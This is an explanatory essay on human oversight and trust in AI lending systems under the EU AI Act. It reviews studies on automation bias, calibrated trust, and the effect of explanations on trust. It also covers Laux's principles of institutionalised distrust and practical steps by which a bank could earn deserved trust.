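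Other features of these studies make supervisors look better. Researchers need many errors to measure how well people catch them, so they plant errors far more often than a working system would make them. Participants also know they are being watched, and they do the task for half an hour instead of every day for years.

Field evidence is sometimes more hopeful than laboratory evidence. Gaudeul and colleagues cite two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry, by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, in which AI helped narrow the gender gap. It corrected evaluators' mistaken beliefs about women, and more women were willing to apply because they expected an AI to treat them more fairly. A laboratory task that begins with a fixed list of applicants can't capture this change in who applies.

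When several kinds of study agree, the direction of their results carries over best to other settings. Wrong advice misled experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones in two tasks. Biased advice shifted the choices of professionals who knew about the bias and of members of the public who did not. A bank could reasonably expect the same of its own staff until it has evidence to the contrary, without assuming that the effect will be as large.

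The bank can get that evidence by adapting these hiring experiments. It could take 200 closed loan files and make two versions of each, identical except for the applicant's first name and nationality. Different officers would then decide the two versions, with the system's recommendation on the screen. If one version gets the loan more often, the bank has found discrimination in the combined work of the officers and the software. It can then run the files through the software alone to see how much of the difference was already in its recommendations.

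## Earning and measuring trust

In its 2019 Communication, the European Commission predicted that ethical AI would win public acceptance and give European companies an advantage. Its White Paper a year later called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" (quoted in Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*). Article 1 of the AI Act still includes promoting uptake among its aims, but *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for people's trust.

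For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations use AI in their core business. Six described a conflict between fairness and profitability. The researchers found all 15 interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common the conflict is.

A bank that wants to test the Commission's prediction on its own lending system has to check whether the system deserves trust, whether the loan officers trust it, and whether applicants accept its decisions. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. Officers can trust a system that wrongly refuses self-employed applicants, and applicants can accept a wrong refusal because the letter was polite.

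People can also reasonably distrust a sound system. Laux and colleagues cite the philosopher Scheman, who argues that groups that have suffered discrimination may have good reason to doubt credentials that satisfy everyone else. The bank therefore shouldn't treat low trust as a communication problem until it has looked into the cause.

An officer depends on the software, but the couple who want to replace their heating also depend on the officer and on the bank's willingness to correct a mistake, so they care about how often the final decision is right.

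### Trust that matches performance

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is. Suppose two banks survey their loan officers, and both groups give their bank's system the same trust rating and expect the same number of correct recommendations.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Recommendations officers expect to be right | 85 in 100 | 85 in 100 |
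| Recommendations that are right | 95 in 100 | 70 in 100 |
| Wrong decisions in 1,000 if officers always follow the system | 50 | 300 |

Officers trust System A too little and System B too much. A campaign to raise trust might help the first bank but would harm the second, which needs a better system or more sceptical officers.

Trust can also match a system's average accuracy but be wrong for every type of case. A third hypothetical system is right on 95% of 600 salaried applicants and 70% of 400 self-employed ones, or 85% overall. An officer who expects 85% accuracy on every file trusts the system too little on salaried applicants and too much on self-employed ones. The bank should therefore compare trust with performance for each type of file, and repeat the comparison after every update, since an officer's opinion of last year's model may not fit this year's.

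Even an officer whose trust in System A is well calibrated can't tell from that alone which five of its 100 recommendations are wrong. She needs evidence from the individual file to identify them, and the bank needs the measures of appropriate reliance described earlier to see whether she uses that evidence.

### Asking people and watching them

In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis describe three ways to measure trust. Perceived trust is what people report, usually in a questionnaire. Demonstrated trust is judged from what they do, such as accepting or rejecting the system's advice. Actual trust combines the two and is the hardest to measure, because researchers also have to find out why people trust the system.

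Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 collected subjective ratings alongside measures of behaviour. Raees and Papangelis argue that the ratings can't replace the behavioural measures. People may greatly trust a system that tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice.

The wording of trust questionnaires can be a problem too. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) used seven statements from a published scale, one of which includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time". An officer who uses System A ought to disagree with that, because the system is wrong in one file out of 20. Yet her disagreement would lower the system's trust score, and a colleague who wrongly agreed would raise it.

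Gao and colleagues left out the scale's only negatively worded statement, "I am wary of the AI", because earlier research had found the scale worked better statistically without it. The technical reason is sound, but the shorter questionnaire no longer measures wariness. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) treats this kind of distrust as a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects people's autonomy.

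The bank could ask its officers, "Out of 100 recommendations on files like this one, how many do you expect to be right?" This is more useful than asking them to rate their trust in the system from one to five, which has no correct answer, because the bank can compare their estimates with the system's record.

Behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of trust. An officer who accepts 90% of recommendations may trust the system, may be in a hurry, or may have reached the same conclusions herself. Asking her how reliable she thinks the system is, as well as observing her decisions, can help to distinguish these explanations. If an officer expects only 70 recommendations in 100 to be right but accepts 98, the bank should look at her workload and what happens to officers who override the system.

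### Explanations and users' trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found a correlation of 0.194 (0.196 in one table) between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the differences in trust. Atf and Lewis call it "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by their own thresholds.

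The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular system well. The studies also measured trust in different ways, 60 with questionnaires and 30 with methods such as interviews and observation.

Atf and Lewis did not compare trust with the systems' performance, so their analysis can't show whether the added trust was deserved. They distinguish "trust enforcement", in which an organisation selects information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", in which it provides all the relevant information and lets them decide. Their definition of trust covers both, so the correlation can't separate them. An explanation that reveals a weakness in a system should lower trust, but it would count as a failure in a study that measured success only by higher trust.

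In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether a language model could make technical explanations easier to understand. In August 2026, 128 people looked at charts explaining the output of seven AI systems, including one for credit risk. Each person saw every chart twice, once on its own and once with a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. Only 75 of the 128 passed all the attention checks, but the results for those 75 were similar.

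Participants in the study by Truss and colleagues rated their own understanding and trust with one statement each. The study did not test whether they really understood the models or whether the predictions deserved more trust, and it gave them no errors to find. Nearly all the added trust was associated with a stronger feeling of understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the charts or may only have given them an illusion of understanding. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who felt they understood the system better also tended to over-rely on it.

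The texts also included performance claims, because Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. For example, the text about a system that inspects circuit boards said that its heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. If true, this is a good reason to trust the system more, but it describes how well the system works, not how it reached its output. The experiment can't show how much of the added trust came from such claims. A bank that tests explanations should leave performance figures out of them or give everyone the same figures.

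Gao and colleagues measured behaviour as well as trust. In their study, 34 people with programming experience saw nine proposed changes to a software project, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. There were three levels of explanation, and each person saw three changes with each level.

| What came with the recommendation | Average trust, out of 5 | Recommendations people followed |
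|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.41 | 67% |
| Review comments | 3.77 | 89% |
| Review comments and detailed explanations in the code | 3.99 | 77% |

People reported the most trust when they saw full explanations, but followed the AI most often when they saw only the review comments. The differences between these two versions could be due to chance. Full explanations clearly raised trust compared with no explanation, and comments alone clearly increased how often people followed the AI.

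Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations gave people more to object to. One participant noticed that the AI's reasons seemed to contradict its recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change. By the study's standard the participant was wrong, because every recommendation matched what the project had really decided. Since there were no bad recommendations, the study couldn't test whether explanations help people withhold trust when they should. The researchers propose adding flawed recommendations in future work. An error in how their software assigned tasks also made some combinations of tasks and explanations more common than others, which may have affected the results.

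A bank therefore cannot learn from any of these three sources whether explanations lead its officers to trust the right recommendations. Together, the sources give it good reason to expect higher trust scores after it adds explanations, even if the system has not improved.

### What affected people accept

Applicants rarely see the software, and most will never learn how often it is wrong. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on whether citizens trust public bodies that use AI. In April 2022 they found only nine empirical studies that fitted their question, and none had participants from the EU. The results may not apply to European applicants, or to banks.

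Some evidence suggests that people value human involvement. In a Japanese experiment by Aoki, people read about AI that helps prepare nursing care plans. More of them trusted a plan made with AI over one made without it if they were told that a human was still involved in the decision. In an American experiment by Yalcin and colleagues, people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic judge, even though they accepted that it might be quicker and cheaper.

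Kennedy and colleagues, however, found that people given advice on geopolitical events and reoffending gave more weight to an algorithm than to human experts. They also gave more weight to an expert who had consulted an algorithm than to one who had not. Laux and colleagues find the evidence for a general aversion to algorithms inconclusive.

The type of decision may explain some of the disagreement. In another experiment, Aoki found that people initially trusted a government chatbot less with questions about parenting than with questions about sorting waste or paying tax. Yalcin and colleagues found that emotional complications in a case reduced trust in the algorithmic judge, while technical ones did not. A couple applying for €18,000 might accept an automated check of their income but want a person to hear why one of them was out of work.

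The evidence that explanations increase acceptance is weaker. In the study by Kennedy and colleagues, making the algorithm more transparent had little effect on trust. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprint. Residents appreciated the detailed explanation of its calculations, but trusted the tool mainly because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company.

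People can also accept AI decisions too easily. Laux and colleagues cite research by Bigman and colleagues, who found that people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. If a bank received fewer complaints after automating its refusals, it would need to check whether its decisions had become fairer or whether people were just less upset by unfair ones.

Aoki's finding about care plans points to a similar danger. People trusted the plan more because they were told that a human was involved, but they had no way of knowing what that human did. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the possibility that supervision creates unwarranted trust in AI. A bank could probably increase applicants' trust by telling them "a loan officer reviewed your application", even if the review took ten seconds. The bank should know how many errors those reviews catch before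 it uses that sentence.

### Has the AI Act changed trust?

The nine studies can't answer this, because they all predate the Act. The three sources on explanations don't address the question either.

It would be hard to measure trust in a particular AI system with a general opinion survey. Laux and colleagues give the example of a survey that asked whether people trusted "the AI science community to do what is right". Someone might trust university researchers and distrust software companies, and neither opinion reveals much about their trust in a particular bank's lending system. In a 2018 survey of Americans by Zhang and Dafoe, people's trust in organisations to develop AI responsibly did not predict their support for AI development.

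The Act's effect on trust is harder to isolate because the main duties for credit scoring do not begin until December 2027. Trust could change before then because of news about the law, new products or a scandal, but not because lending systems had already been required to meet those duties. The exemption for older systems may offer a useful comparison. Researchers could survey applicants before and after the duties begin, both at banks with exempt tools and at similar banks whose tools are covered. They should also measure error rates in both groups, since it would be a bad result if trust rose but decisions did not improve.

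### Does the Act confuse trustworthy with acceptable?

Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission defined trustworthiness too narrowly when it proposed the Act in 2021, in effect treating an AI system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. The proposal prohibited AI with unacceptable risks and allowed high-risk AI if its remaining risks were acceptable and it passed a check before sale.

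They object first to who decides whether a risk is acceptable. That decision requires values as well as technical knowledge. An engineer can estimate that a lending model will wrongly refuse 30 people in 1,000, but can't determine through engineering whether 30 is too many. The proposal left much of this judgement to providers, who want to sell the system, and gave the people affected no defined role.

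Laux and colleagues' second objection is that a check before sale comes too early. In their view, an organisation has to establish and maintain trustworthiness through repeated controls, communication and accountability. A bank's model that performs well in 2027 may perform badly after a recession, and the bank may stop listening to complaints.

Legally labelling a system "trustworthy" blurs the difference between whether people should trust it and whether they do. If a provider adds human supervision that doesn't work, people may trust the system more even though it is no safer.

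Some of this criticism no longer applies. The Act gives affected people a right to an explanation in some cases and lets them complain to a supervisory authority. It also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they are sold. But Article 9 still requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable. And under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance without review by an outside body.

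*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) offers a partial defence. It accepts that judgements about acceptable risk will not make AI more trustworthy unless the people who make them have legitimacy, but argues that the law can still use a standard of reasonableness. This seems right, since no lending system will be free of errors and someone has to decide how many to tolerate. The bank could make the decision more legitimate by involving consumer groups and rejected applicants, and by publishing its reasons.

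### Oversight built on distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing supervision on the assumption that supervisors will sometimes fail. He takes the idea from the sociologist Sztompka, who describes it as a paradox of democracy that people can trust a democratic government partly because its institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may abuse their power. Elections, courts and limited terms of office are all based on distrust, and they give citizens better grounds for trust.

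Supervisors can fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Laux considers both supervisors who influence a decision before it takes effect, such as the loan officer, and those who review it afterwards, such as an auditor. He suggests six principles, which the table applies to the bank.

| Principle | What could go wrong | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Supervisors may be unable to do the job | Test them, and explain in writing why the arrangement is good enough |
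| Periodical mandates | Auditors may go easy on a client who can rehire them | Change auditors at fixed intervals |
| Collective decisions | One person's bias may decide a case | Have three people decide difficult appeals |
| Limited competence of institutions | One body may gain too much power | Keep the team that audits lending separate from the team that lends |
| Justiciability and accountability | Failures may have no consequences | Give applicants an appeal, and accept liability for negligent reviews |
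| Transparency | Supervision may exist only for show | Publish what supervisors do and how they perform in tests |

The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years is harder to co-opt but may have only just learned how the system works. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes instead of correcting them. Laux doubts that the Act's two-person rule for biometric identification would improve judgements, because two people are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their views, and he would add a third.

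The proposal doesn't accuse officers of wrongdoing, though it may sound insulting to conscientious ones. A bank that requires two signatures for a large payment isn't accusing either employee of theft. Good test results also give an officer evidence to show if someone blames her for an error. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* notes that a person can trust and distrust the same thing in different respects. An officer might reasonably trust the software's arithmetic but distrust its employment records.

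Laux's argument is stronger on how to make supervision deserve trust than on how to get people to trust it. He draws on democratic theory and has not tested whether the six principles raise public trust in AI. Openness can even reduce trust. Laux and colleagues write that the annual reports to Parliament that British law required on the use of animals in laboratories seemed only to increase mistrust of scientists and drug companies.

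### When people can't check for themselves

The main reply to worries about public trust is that people constantly depend on things they can't inspect. Airline passengers rely on inspectors, accident investigators and courts instead of examining the aircraft themselves, and the couple could likewise trust a lending system without understanding it.

According to *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, the AI Act follows this approach as a system of governance that provides stand-ins for personal knowledge. A high-risk system must carry the CE marking, the symbol that a product conforms to EU rules, and regulators oversee the process behind it. Laux and colleagues also accept that people without technical knowledge can judge whether a developer is willing to undergo outside review, even if they can't judge the review itself.

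This is a good argument as long as the institutions work. For a credit-scoring system, the CE marking reflects the provider's own assessment, so the couple shouldn't mistake it for an independent audit. Laux and colleagues warn that even outside auditors may favour the companies they assess, in the hope of repeat business, if they depend on those companies for fees. Of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed, two reported financial pressure on auditors to approve compliance, and ten described having to put "blind faith" in other companies' compliance.

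Redress protects people only if they use it. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 50 people a year and five of them appeal. Even a perfect appeals procedure would leave 45 wrong decisions in place. The bank can do better by treating each successful appeal as a sign of a wider fault. If the couple prove that their employment record was out of date, the bank should look for everyone else it refused because of an old record.

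Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm, but it has gaps. In 2023, Laux placed some hope in a proposed EU directive on AI liability, but noted that the draft did not appear to apply if a human supervisor came between the AI's output and the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, but it compensates for harm such as injury and damaged property, not for purely financial losses such as the cost of a refused loan. The couple would have a better chance of compensation under the GDPR, which lets people claim for damage caused by unlawful processing of personal data.

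### Steps towards deserved trust

A bank that wants deserved trust should start with its decisions and leave its publicity until later.

1. Measure how often final decisions are wrong. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) criticised the draft Act for never mentioning that statistical tests depend on random samples. If the bank picks 300 decisions at random and independent reviewers find factual errors in 15, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. If it picks 300 easy files, the result says almost nothing about the rest.
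2. Disclose the error rates in words that applicants can follow. A notice might read: "We checked 300 randomly chosen decisions from last year and found that 15 relied on a wrong fact." The bank should give separate figures for groups such as the self-employed, and state how many planted errors its officers caught.
3. Pay for an outside audit, but don't let the lending department choose the auditor or decide what to publish. Two of the professionals interviewed by McCormack and colleagues wanted certificates that rest on measurable evidence, and the bank can ask for the same from its software supplier.
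4. Make it easy to challenge a decision, and publish how many people appeal and how many succeed.
5. Compare trust with performance. Ask officers how many recommendations in 100 they expect to be right, then show them the real figure for each type of file. Ask applicants whether they felt fairly treated, including those who lost an appeal.

Disclosure has a commercial risk that the Commission's prediction overlooks. If one bank publishes a 5% error rate and its competitors publish nothing, customers may conclude that the honest bank is the worst. Trustworthiness can give a company an advantage only if customers can compare the company with its competitors. Laux wants technical standards under the Act to require information on how well human supervisors perform, and the same argument supports requiring the error rates of final decisions.

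Trust may fall after the bank publishes its figures, and the bank should check whether the fall was justified before trying to reverse it. If officers used to expect 85 correct recommendations in 100 from a system that gets 70 right, and now expect 70, the disclosure has corrected their expectations.
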